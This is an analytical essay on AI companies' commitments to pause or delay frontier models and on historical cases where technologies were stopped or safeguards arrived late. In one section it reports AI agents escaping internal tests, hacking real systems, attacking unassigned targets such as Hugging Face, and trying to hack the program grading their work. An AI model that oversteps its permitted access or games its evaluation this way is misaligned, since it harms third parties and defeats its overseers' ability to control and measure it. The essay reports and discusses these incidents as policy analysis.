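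The current version, 3.4, promises a delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that automates AI research or greatly speeds it up:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
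- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Anthropic makes no firm promise for the situation in between, where rivals are close and at least one is careless. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Yet this situation may be the most likely, since Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

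The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to have safeguards in place before releasing a model with "high" capability and while developing one with "critical" capability. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust these requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework required a safety review before the company launched a model that had reached one of its critical capability levels.

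### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's two promises to delay depend on its threshold for automated research. The company considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due to automation. Doubling means making two ordinary years of progress in one, so if the effective scale of its models would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) instead.

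In August 2026 Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than double. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the unredacted evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

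On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In principle, a decision based on forecasts leaves time to prepare, but Anthropic also admitted that in the past it had not noticed a significant acceleration until afterwards. Zinner describes Anthropic's main safeguards for this stage as plans, including recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for threats. The safeguards therefore seem to be behind the capability, or at best level with it.

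### The Mythos restriction

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The hacking ability had appeared at least two months before the safeguards, but most people got access only once the safeguards existed. Researchers likewise waited for safeguards before running the riskiest recombinant DNA experiments.

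The government also intervened, taking Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricting access to OpenAI's, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

### The calls to slow down

The employees who signed the July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down, which they said the world lacked. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The petition eventually received 1,386 signatures.

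CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that several companies found that summer that their models had escaped from internal tests, and that some of the models had hacked into real systems. In the incident that most alarmed Amodei, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the barriers around the tests had failed, which showed that the agents' capabilities had outpaced the safeguards. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet.

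Amodei called for a slower pace in September. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Amodei proposed first giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would let outsiders check a slowdown but would not cause one.

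### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November Amodei described three decisions, which some news reports ran together:

- *Training*: Anthropic had put off the pretraining (the initial stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to steal in order to copy it.
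- *Release*: it had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not good enough for more capable ones.
- *Internal use*: it had limited employees' use of one model while it tested it further and strengthened its monitoring.

In the second and third decisions, the models were finished before the safeguards they needed. The training delay at least gave the safeguards a chance to be ready first, since the next model did not exist yet. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular security incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

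*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

### How much time does this buy?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the delay, and the delayed AI model will benefit from what they learn.

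Amodei also announced an experiment: for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer. These waits have a larger effect because they recur with each new model. Lifland's median estimates assume that developers keep them up throughout the period of rapid progress:

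| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model, so its similar results are not an independent check. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by only about four months, because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which would be nearly as good. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, which are very uncertain, nothing he has proposed since would delay superintelligence by that long.

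The training delay was partly meant to make a particular model harder to steal. It could succeed at that even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date as they would have without it, so counting days undervalues the delay in that respect. Whether it succeeds will depend on what Anthropic has fixed by January.

### Should one company stop alone?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks developers should stop unconditionally, whatever their rivals do. He calculates that if AI needs six more generations to escape human control, six 14-day waits would delay that by 84 days. Amodei's reply to such demands is that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because advanced AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not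 be built safely.

A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) put rough numbers on this defence. Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. But Anthropic might not get there first even if it carried on. If its chance of doing so were one in four, the overall chance of a good outcome would be

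0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.65

Stopping would be better if it raised the rivals' chance of success from 60 per cent to more than 65, for example by easing the race or alarming governments into acting. The argument therefore depends on how much Anthropic's presence speeds up everyone else. Amodei believes Anthropic leads rivals to adopt better safety practices, and says they often copy a practice after recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also draws rivals into a race to superintelligence. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if the talks failed.

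Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, limit what any one company's restraint can achieve. A developer cannot recall copies already downloaded, and users can undo its precautions, as one user did with the genetic model Evo 2. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so if a company keeps a dangerous model private, others may soon build one with the same abilities.

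### Antitrust law and self-interest

Companies that slow down together may break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. In September Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

A company that delays its own model avoids this problem, and so would a law that applied to everyone. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This would hold the whole industry to something close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February. Lifland would rather limit the computing power companies can use for AI research.

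Critics suspect that Anthropic's caution is partly good marketing. The company announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, and they rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise fits poorly with Amodei's description of the delay as a significant concession, since investors evidently did not expect it to cost much, but it does not show that the delay was insincere. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people had protested outside the company's headquarters, calling for a ban on AI that builds better AI.

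Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement. A second commenter replied that if the company were using the delay to hide rapid development, an employee would probably expose it. Moving more than 100 people away from building models would also be a large sacrifice to make for a pretence.

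The evaluators now inside Anthropic, who include METR staff, should be better placed to check. But when METR reviewed the August risk report, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published review. METR described the redactions that were important to its conclusions, but readers could not see what was removed. According to Zinner, METR said in a related assessment that it could not share forecasts about future models, among other things. Outsiders therefore cannot properly check the basis for Anthropic's November decision that it had met its threshold.

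## What separates the technologies that were stopped from those that went ahead?

The size of the risk explains little about which technologies institutions stopped. AI companies have kept building more capable models although some of their leaders put the chance of disaster at 20 or 25 per cent. Austria abandoned a finished nuclear reactor, and funders declined to support work on mirror bacteria, without an agreed estimate of the danger. Who had the power to stop a project, and whether they wanted it to succeed, mattered more. Researchers who have studied restraint more systematically have proposed other factors, some better supported by the historical cases than others.

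### Surveys of restraint

Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases in which someone delayed, declined to build or abandoned a technology, though he says many need much more analysis. He distinguishes cases where one party chose restraint alone, several parties coordinated it or outsiders imposed it. He also rates how strong the restraint was and how well it might transfer to advanced AI, and calls these ratings subjective.

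Only a few of the cases seem to have been about risk. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay attributes long delays to causes such as cultural preferences, bureaucratic infighting and earlier investments that drew money elsewhere. Some of these explanations are doubtful. He says Americans abandoned electric cars in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring, but poor batteries are at least as plausible a reason. His clearest examples of restraint over risk are nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several space-based missile defences, proposals the United States dropped partly because of the risks and partly because of treaty commitments.

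Maas thinks a single party is more likely to stop developing a technology when it is far from completion and earns nothing in the meantime, when one institution controls it, or when the public dislikes it. These conditions are weaker or absent for AI.

AI Impacts studied only three technologies, but in more depth: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine *challenge trials*, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. A challenge trial might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers ran the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts says in one place that earlier trials could have saved many thousands of lives, while its summary table gives 100,000 to a million. The danger in these trials is to the volunteers, so the delay is evidence that institutions will give up large benefits,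 but not evidence of how they treat a small chance of catastrophe.

AI Impacts mainly credits social norms, especially when regulators enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules would have risked losing its standing in medicine as well as being fined. But norms are mostly local, which is why building a reactor is acceptable in France but not in Italy. Scientists have more influence across borders, particularly while a field is young and officials defer to what they see as the scientific view. After a prominent journal editor broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years.

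AI Impacts' main doubt about its own findings is whether anyone was really tempted to pursue the technologies that were stopped. Society would have gained a great deal from earlier vaccines or more reactors, but much of the gain would have been better public health, which companies could not sell, so forgoing it took them little restraint. AI Impacts therefore cannot say whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion.

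### How often do regulators stop something harmless?

Institutions that go ahead often say that they cannot stop for every scare. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tested how common false alarms are. They collected 88 cases that other writers had described as over-regulation, and accepted only four. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, later presented the results for the European Environment Agency. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions: regulators had acted on the suspected risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 per cent) that the risk was not there. Their verdicts were:

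| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Three of the four false alarms were about saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. The fourth was about a possible flu pandemic, which is closer to a global catastrophe. In early 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died after catching a flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, who had chaired the Apollo quarantine committee and by then ran the CDC, recommended producing enough vaccine for the whole country. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread. The government instead vaccinated about 40 million people. It suspended the programme that December because a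 rare and sometimes fatal nerve disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people. The pandemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, given what officials knew.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the 2007 study's criteria counted highly uncertain risks as real. For example, the study treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, which is the same mistake as reading an upper limit on a collider's risk as an estimate. Cox argued that researchers using such criteria could miss false alarms even if there were many.

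Four out of 88 is not an error rate for precaution, because critics of regulation supplied the examples and more than a third remain unsettled. If all the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41 per cent. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently. The list also has no separate entry for the 1970s rules on recombinant DNA, which look like a good candidate for a fifth false alarm, since biologists later found most of them unnecessary. The study does show that many supposed over-reactions were not over-reactions, but it cannot show that institutions rarely over-react.

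### Who could say no

The people with the power to stop a project often wanted it to go ahead:

| Decision | Outcome | Who could stop it | What stopping or waiting would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity test | Went ahead | The project's own leaders and the government | Time in a war |
| Apollo 11 landing | Went ahead | NASA, after regulators gave up most of their power | Perhaps a few months |
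| Challenger launch | Went ahead | NASA and its contractor | Probably a few days |
| Particle colliders | Went ahead | The laboratories and the governments that funded them | Research on expensive machines |
| Recombinant DNA | Paused and resumed | The scientists, then their main funder | A few months' work on some experiments |
| Virus hunting (DEEP VZN) | Stopped | The agency that funded it | The rest of a $125 million programme |
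| Harvard balloon | Stopped | The launch company and Harvard | A small experiment |
| Zwentendorf | Stopped | Austrian voters | A finished power station |
| German reactors | Stopped | The federal government | Working power stations, and more pollution from coal |

This pattern has exceptions. The American nuclear regulator licensed the Shoreham plant even though it did not need the plant's electricity. The biologists of 1974 and Anthropic in 2026 paused their own work, though only for months or weeks. The cases are also well-documented ones rather than a random sample, and there are too few to separate factors that tend to occur together. Still, the pattern is strong enough to justify doubt when a developer is the only judge of its own technology.

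An independent regulator does not guarantee caution either. AI Impacts thinks regulators lean towards refusing approval, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but gives them little credit for approving something useful. But Hansen and Tickner think agencies lean towards doing nothing, because once they acknowledge a hazard they have to deal with it, and the industry may accuse them of creating hysteria.

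The effect of a regulator doing nothing depends on whether the technology needs approval before use or is already running. Pig-tissue transplants needed approval, so a regulator could stop them by not acting. Fukushima's reactors were already running when TEPCO received its tsunami estimate, and regulatory inaction let them continue. AI is closer to the Fukushima case, because developers have mostly been able to train and release models without prior approval.

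### Money, weapons and substitutes

Who is harmed by stopping explains these decisions better than the total harm does. Delaying the Challenger launch would have done the country little harm, but the managers making the decision would have borne it. Closing Germany's nuclear plants did far more harm, but largely through pollution deaths whose victims could not be identified, so the government could withstand it politically.

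Military value made stopping harder, and officials may have exaggerated it. The Cannikin test, for example, went ahead on national security grounds, but the Army hardly used the warhead being tested. Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) attributes such optimism to wishful thinking, the American forces' "can-do" culture, and programme managers who oversell their projects to win funding.

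Governments have still given up weapons. Besides the cruise missiles and space defences, Maas notes that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust. Countries that already had nuclear bombs presumably lost little by this. Sweden is a better test because it had no bomb. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) reports that Sweden could have built one by the late 1950s but formally abandoned its programme in 1968. Its leaders doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone and wanted the money for the welfare state, and the public had turned against the idea.

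Commercial interests do not always win either. Companies clearly had money at stake in genetically modified crops and nuclear power, but Europe put an effective moratorium on the crops and Germany phased out its reactors. Harrison estimates that protests raised the chance of the moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points and the chance of the phase-out by 10 to 30. These figures are little more than guesses. Harrison, who has taken part in protests against AI, spent only a few hours on each case.

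Institutions can stop a technology more easily when it has a substitute, and stopping does less harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Hansen and Tickner argue that slow approval of food irradiation did consumers little harm because producers could make food safer through better hygiene. Austria and Germany could use coal instead of nuclear power, though coal was itself deadly. But a substitute is not essential. The United States has banned funding for some virus experiments even though a study it commissioned found that parts of the field had benefits that would be hard to get by other means.

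Visible harm often prompts action, but institutions have also acted without it. Germany reversed its nuclear policy within days of Fukushima, and the US government paused virus research after a series of laboratory accidents. AI Impacts notes that opponents of a technology still cite such events decades later, but is unsure how much the events created the opposition and how much they just gave it memorable examples. Fukushima probably did both in Germany, since an earlier government had already planned to close the reactors. Austria's vote, the 1974 pause and the campaign against mirror life all came before any major disaster of the kind people feared.

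### When one optimist is enough

Trinity and the colliders went ahead although very few organisations could have carried out either project, so a small number of capable actors does not guarantee restraint. Restraint is hard to sustain when many actors can each launch a project alone, even if they all mean well, because the one with the most favourable view of the project decides for everybody (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*).

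Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each actor has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is worthwhile. If one actor can launch it, the chance of a mistaken launch is 10 per cent. If five actors judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

and with twenty actors it is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet with reflective particles. Nineteen decide against it and the twentieth goes ahead, though none of them has become more reckless or less competent.

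Adding vetoes stops more dangerous projects, but it also stops more useful ones. If twenty bodies can each veto a good project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly opposing it, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will block it. Vetoes can also block good safeguards. NASA, for example, had the power to veto a stricter Apollo quarantine.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an actor who favours a project while others hold back should treat their reluctance as evidence against it. In one version of their model, an actor deciding alone should proceed if its estimate of the project's value is above zero. With four actors, each should proceed only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation (the typical size of an error) above zero. This advice assumes that the actors care about the common good and know roughly how many others are in the same position. A company that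 expects to profit from the project has a reason to ignore it.

The calculation exaggerates the danger when actors make the same mistakes. AI developers read much of the same research and hire from one another, so the judgments of twenty developers are not independent. The number of capable actors may also be smaller than it looks. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation crushes such a cluster, the cluster typically does not just move abroad. Stopping people from copying an existing technology is much harder. At several stages of the AI supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, so governments have somewhere to intervene. But intervening there does not help with open-weight models that are already public.

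Rival developers may also have more reason to wait for each other than people often assume. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. Each believes that the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if it gets there first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Rushing makes sense if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is waiting, it raises the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points, which victory is unlikely to justify. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do better to rush whatever the other did, because two countries that trust each other to wait have no reason to break the arrangement.

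Mutual restraint fails if one side thinks the danger is imaginary, because that side will rush ahead whatever the other does. As with the unilateralist's curse, the outcome then depends on whoever is least worried.

### Were the halted technologies worth having?

A sceptic could reject all these factors and say that people only give up technologies they did not much want. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) takes a strong form of this view, arguing that AI agents able to replace human workers entirely will inevitably arrive because they will be so useful. Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects this determinism and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. Both sides have a stake in the debate, since Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil's company, Mechanize, aims to automate the whole economy, and Drago also runs a company.

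Many of the technologies that were stopped, including Harvard's balloon, mirror bacteria and the pig organs of the 1990s, were not working businesses. American nuclear power was, but its decline began before Three Mile Island, the accident that people usually blame. According to Hansen and Tickner, American utilities had 191 reactors planned or under construction in September 1974 and had already delayed 57 of them by a year or more. By November 1975, more than three years before the accident, they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. The main causes were inflation, expensive borrowing and weak demand for electricity.

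Institutions have stopped technologies that people still wanted. Germany's reactors are the strongest example because they were working and profitable. Austria's Zwentendorf nuclear plant needed only fuel to start running. The US government paused some flu research although the researchers had funding and wanted to continue. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA work even though the technology was attractive enough to create an industry.

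In these cases, developers and owners of valuable technologies gave them up voluntarily only for short periods. Voters and governments imposed the lasting halts. Anthropic also fits this pattern, since it kept Mythos-class models from the public for only about two months.

Germany and Austria rejected nuclear power, but other countries kept using it. That matters less for nuclear power, because the danger grows roughly with the number of reactors, so a country that closes its own makes its people safer. AI Impacts warns that AI may be different. If a single powerful system could endanger the whole world, a ban as successful as Austria's would protect nobody unless every other country capable of building the system also held back.

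## How often do safeguards come before the danger?

Safeguards came before the danger in six of thirteen past cases on a generous reading, and in one on a strict reading. In all thirteen, the danger was real and people went ahead for at least a while. Either figure is a poor forecast for AI because the cases are few, famous and easy to classify differently. They are still a reason not to assume that safeguards will be ready.

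Two of the thirteen cases, steam boilers and nuclear weapons, are new in this section. Nobody doubted that either was dangerous, so we can learn little from them about how institutions treat a small chance of catastrophe. But they show how late a safeguard can come even when everyone sees the need for it.

### Boiler codes and nuclear locks

By one disputed account, James Watt distrusted the boilers of his day and used his patent to stop others from building high-pressure steam engines. The patent expired in 1800, high-pressure engines spread, and boilers began to explode. After a deadly explosion in London, a British parliamentary committee recommended in 1817 that inspectors test boilers and that every boiler have two safety valves. *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes how explosions were still killing many people at mid-century and prompting inquiries and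 demands for government action.

The United States acted first on steamboats. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the Steamboat Act of 1852, which created an inspection service and brought in new safety devices. Factory boilers remained a problem. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports that the country had about 100,000 boilers by 1890 and that more than 2,000 exploded in the decade after the society's founding in 1880. That is an average of at least one boiler in 500 each year. Between 1850 and 1890, owners raised the typical boiler pressure from 30 to 80 pounds per square inch.

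ASME notes that most boiler explosions did local damage and attracted little attention elsewhere. One exception, on 10 March 1905, levelled a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. ASME formed a committee to write standards in 1911, as *Pressure vessel safety* recounts, and published its first boiler code in 1915, more than a century after high-pressure boilers came into use.

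Nuclear weapons needed protection against unauthorised use as well as accidents. A *permissive action link* is a lock that prevents a weapon from being armed without a code. According to a National Security Archive photo caption, President Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for such locks were under way. Officials were worried about "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, dated 6 June 1962, Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all the weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces.

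The commitment came 17 years after the first bomb, but only about eight years after 1954, when the United States began stationing nuclear weapons in Europe and theft by an ally became a practical worry. It did not cover every weapon. According to the United States Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials in August 1963 were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding about long-range missiles based in the United States. The locks also cannot be credited for the absence of any known unauthorized nuclear detonation in the years before they were introduced.

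### Coding the cases

The table below classifies each case by what the institution decided and by when an adequate safeguard existed. The safeguard came before anyone could cause the harm, before first use, only after use began (usually following harm or a near miss), or never.

The last column shows whether a safeguard came first under each of two standards. The generous standard requires that people had the safeguard in place before general use or the riskiest work, and that it has not failed badly since. The strict standard also requires that the safeguard existed as soon as the activity could do the harm, and that it worked when something went wrong.

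| Case | Decision | When an adequate safeguard existed | Safeguard first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers (from about 1800) | Went ahead | After harm: US code in 1915 | No |
| Unauthorised use of nuclear weapons (from 1945) | Went ahead; transfers to allies paused and resumed | After first use: locks ordered in 1962 | No |
| Castle Bravo fallout (1954) | Went ahead | Never: the danger zone was too small | No |
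| American power reactors (from 1957) | Went ahead after review | Before first use: containment buildings | Yes, on both standards |
| German reactors (1960s to 2023) | Stopped | Before first use: containment buildings | Generous only |
| Recombinant DNA (1973) | Paused and resumed | After the capability, before the riskiest work: rules of 1975–76 | Generous only |
| Shuttle booster seals (1981 to 1986) | Went ahead over dissent | After harm: new joints in 1988 | No |
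| Pig-tissue transplants (1990s) | Paused and resumed | After first use: virus tests from 1997 | No |
| Tsunami at Fukushima (2008 estimate) | Went ahead over dissent | After harm: stricter rules after 2011 | No |
| Altered bird flu (2011) | Paused and resumed; US funding partly banned in 2026 | Secure laboratories before; oversight policy only from 2012 | Generous only |
| Weapons advice from Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Went ahead after review | Before release: filters | Generous only |
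| Hacking by Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Paused and resumed | After the capability, before general release | Generous only |
| AI agents that escaped tests (2026) | Went ahead; Anthropic later suspended one training run | After a near miss: still in preparation | No |
| Zwentendorf (1978) | Stopped | Containment built, never used | Not counted: stopped first |
| Shoreham (1989) | Stopped | Evacuation plan disputed to the end | Not counted: stopped first |
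| Harvard balloon (2021) | Stopped | Never, for termination shock | Not counted: stopped first |
| DEEP VZN virus hunting (2023) | Stopped | Never, for misuse of published results | Not counted: stopped first |
| Mirror life (2024 to 2026) | Stopped | Never, apart from not making it | Not counted: stopped first |
| Trinity and the atmosphere (1945) | Went ahead after review | None needed | Not counted: no real hazard |
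| Apollo 11 quarantine (1969) | Went ahead over dissent | Never: the quarantine leaked | Not counted: no real hazard |
| Cannikin earthquake (1971) | Went ahead over dissent | Never | Not counted: feared harm did not occur |
| Brookhaven collider (2000) | Went ahead after review and over dissent | None needed | Not counted: no real hazard |
| Large Hadron Collider (2008) | Went ahead after review and over dissent | None needed | Not counted: no real hazard |

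Of the 23 decisions, 13 were to go ahead, 6 to stop, and 4 to pause and resume. The last five rows are evidence of how well institutions make decisions, but not of whether safeguards arrive in time, because in those cases there was probably no danger to guard against. Leaving out Apollo, however, makes the record of safeguards look better, because its quarantine failed.

Several of these classifications are debatable. One could also set recombinant DNA apart, since the organisms turned out to be much safer than the biologists feared. American reactors pass the strict test because the containment building at Three Mile Island largely held, although the emergency cooling did not prevent damage to the core.

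Two of the six cases that count as successes on a generous reading, recombinant DNA and Mythos, do so only because someone held back the work or the release until protection was ready. They support the safeguards-first assumption if it is a promise to wait for safeguards, but not if it is a forecast that safeguards will arrive before the danger.

### Working out the base rate

A simple way to turn a few cases into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. With *k* successes in *n* cases, the estimated chance of success next time is

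(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, then adjusts for the observed cases. With the added numbers, a short run of failures doesn't imply that success is impossible. For example, no successes in three cases gives an estimated success rate of one in five.

On the generous standard the estimate is

(6 + 1) / (13 + 2) = 7/15 ≈ 47 per cent

and on the strict standard it is

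(1 + 1) / (13 + 2) = 2/15 ≈ 13 per cent

Other defensible choices move it further:

| Coding | Successes | Cases | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous, counting the five projects stopped first as successes | 11 | 18 | 60 per cent |
| Generous | 6 | 13 | 47 per cent |
| Generous, counting recombinant DNA and Mythos as failures | 4 | 13 | 33 per cent |
| Strict, leaving out German reactors, bird flu and Claude Opus 4, whose safeguards no serious accident has tested | 1 | 10 | 17 per cent |
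| Strict | 1 | 13 | 13 per cent |
| Strict, counting American reactors as a failure | 0 | 13 | 7 per cent |

The answer ranges from 7 to 60 per cent, mostly because of disagreement over what counts as a safeguard that came before the danger. There is hardly any disagreement about what happened.

Even if the thirteen cases were a random sample, chance would still make the estimates uncertain. The rule gives a 95 per cent range of about 23 to 71 per cent on the generous standard and 2 to 34 per cent on the strict one.

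### Why the sample is poor

The sample probably contains too many failures, because a safeguard that works leaves little to write about. If successes are half as likely as failures to be recorded, the six successes in the generous count represent twelve, and the estimate rises from 47 to 62 per cent.

The cases are also not independent. Three involve power reactors, which share designs and engineers, and three involve AI models from a few rival companies. If each group counts as one case, nine cases remain and the generous estimate falls to between 27 and 45 per cent, depending on how one codes the two groups.

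The choice of what to count as one case can matter even more. Drug companies today must show regulators that a medicine is safe before selling it, so counting each new medicine would add thousands of successes. Counting the industry as one case would add a failure, because the United States introduced that requirement in 1938, after a medicine had killed about a hundred people. It is unclear whether AI is more like a new product in a regulated industry or an industry in its early years.

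Many of the cases also threatened only local harm. Seven involved dangers that might have spread around the world: nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA, pig viruses, altered flu and the three AI cases. For these seven, the generous estimate is 56 per cent and the strict one is 11 per cent. But none of them can be a case where safeguards failed completely, since a global catastrophe might have left nobody to record it.

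### The case for optimism

Someone can accept all this and still be optimistic, because late safeguards may be good enough. The fullest argument of this kind is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did, and that people will have time to adapt.

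"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. Each step has its own speed limit. Factories got little benefit from electricity until nearly forty years after the first power station, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not safely let them learn from crashes.

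Organisations are most cautious where mistakes do serious harm. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think failures like this explain why organisations making important decisions about people still mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods.

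They also expect regulation to stop companies from competing by cutting corners on safety. This happened with steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation once companies had to bear the costs of their own accidents. Regulators of self-driving cars had the power to revoke licences from the start. Cruise, one of the more aggressive companies, lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo.

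For dangers that nobody foresees, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. Governments would strengthen defences at the point of attack, such as by screening orders for dangerous genetic material, filtering fraudulent email and repairing software. They would also require companies to report accidents and protect whistleblowers. These measures would help no matter who or what caused the harm. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies could create a single point of failure, because one leak or mistake would defeat the protection.

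There is also an economic reason for hope. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes models in which societies spend a growing share of their resources on safety as they get richer, because another year of life becomes worth more to them than more consumption. The rising share of research devoted to health fits this prediction. In one such model, faster growth can lower the total risk because society becomes rich enough to protect itself sooner.

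The historical examples support only part of this argument. Steamboats, mines and meatpacking became safer after many people had died, which is evidence that institutions learn from accidents but not that they prepare for them. Self-driving cars are a better example of preparation.

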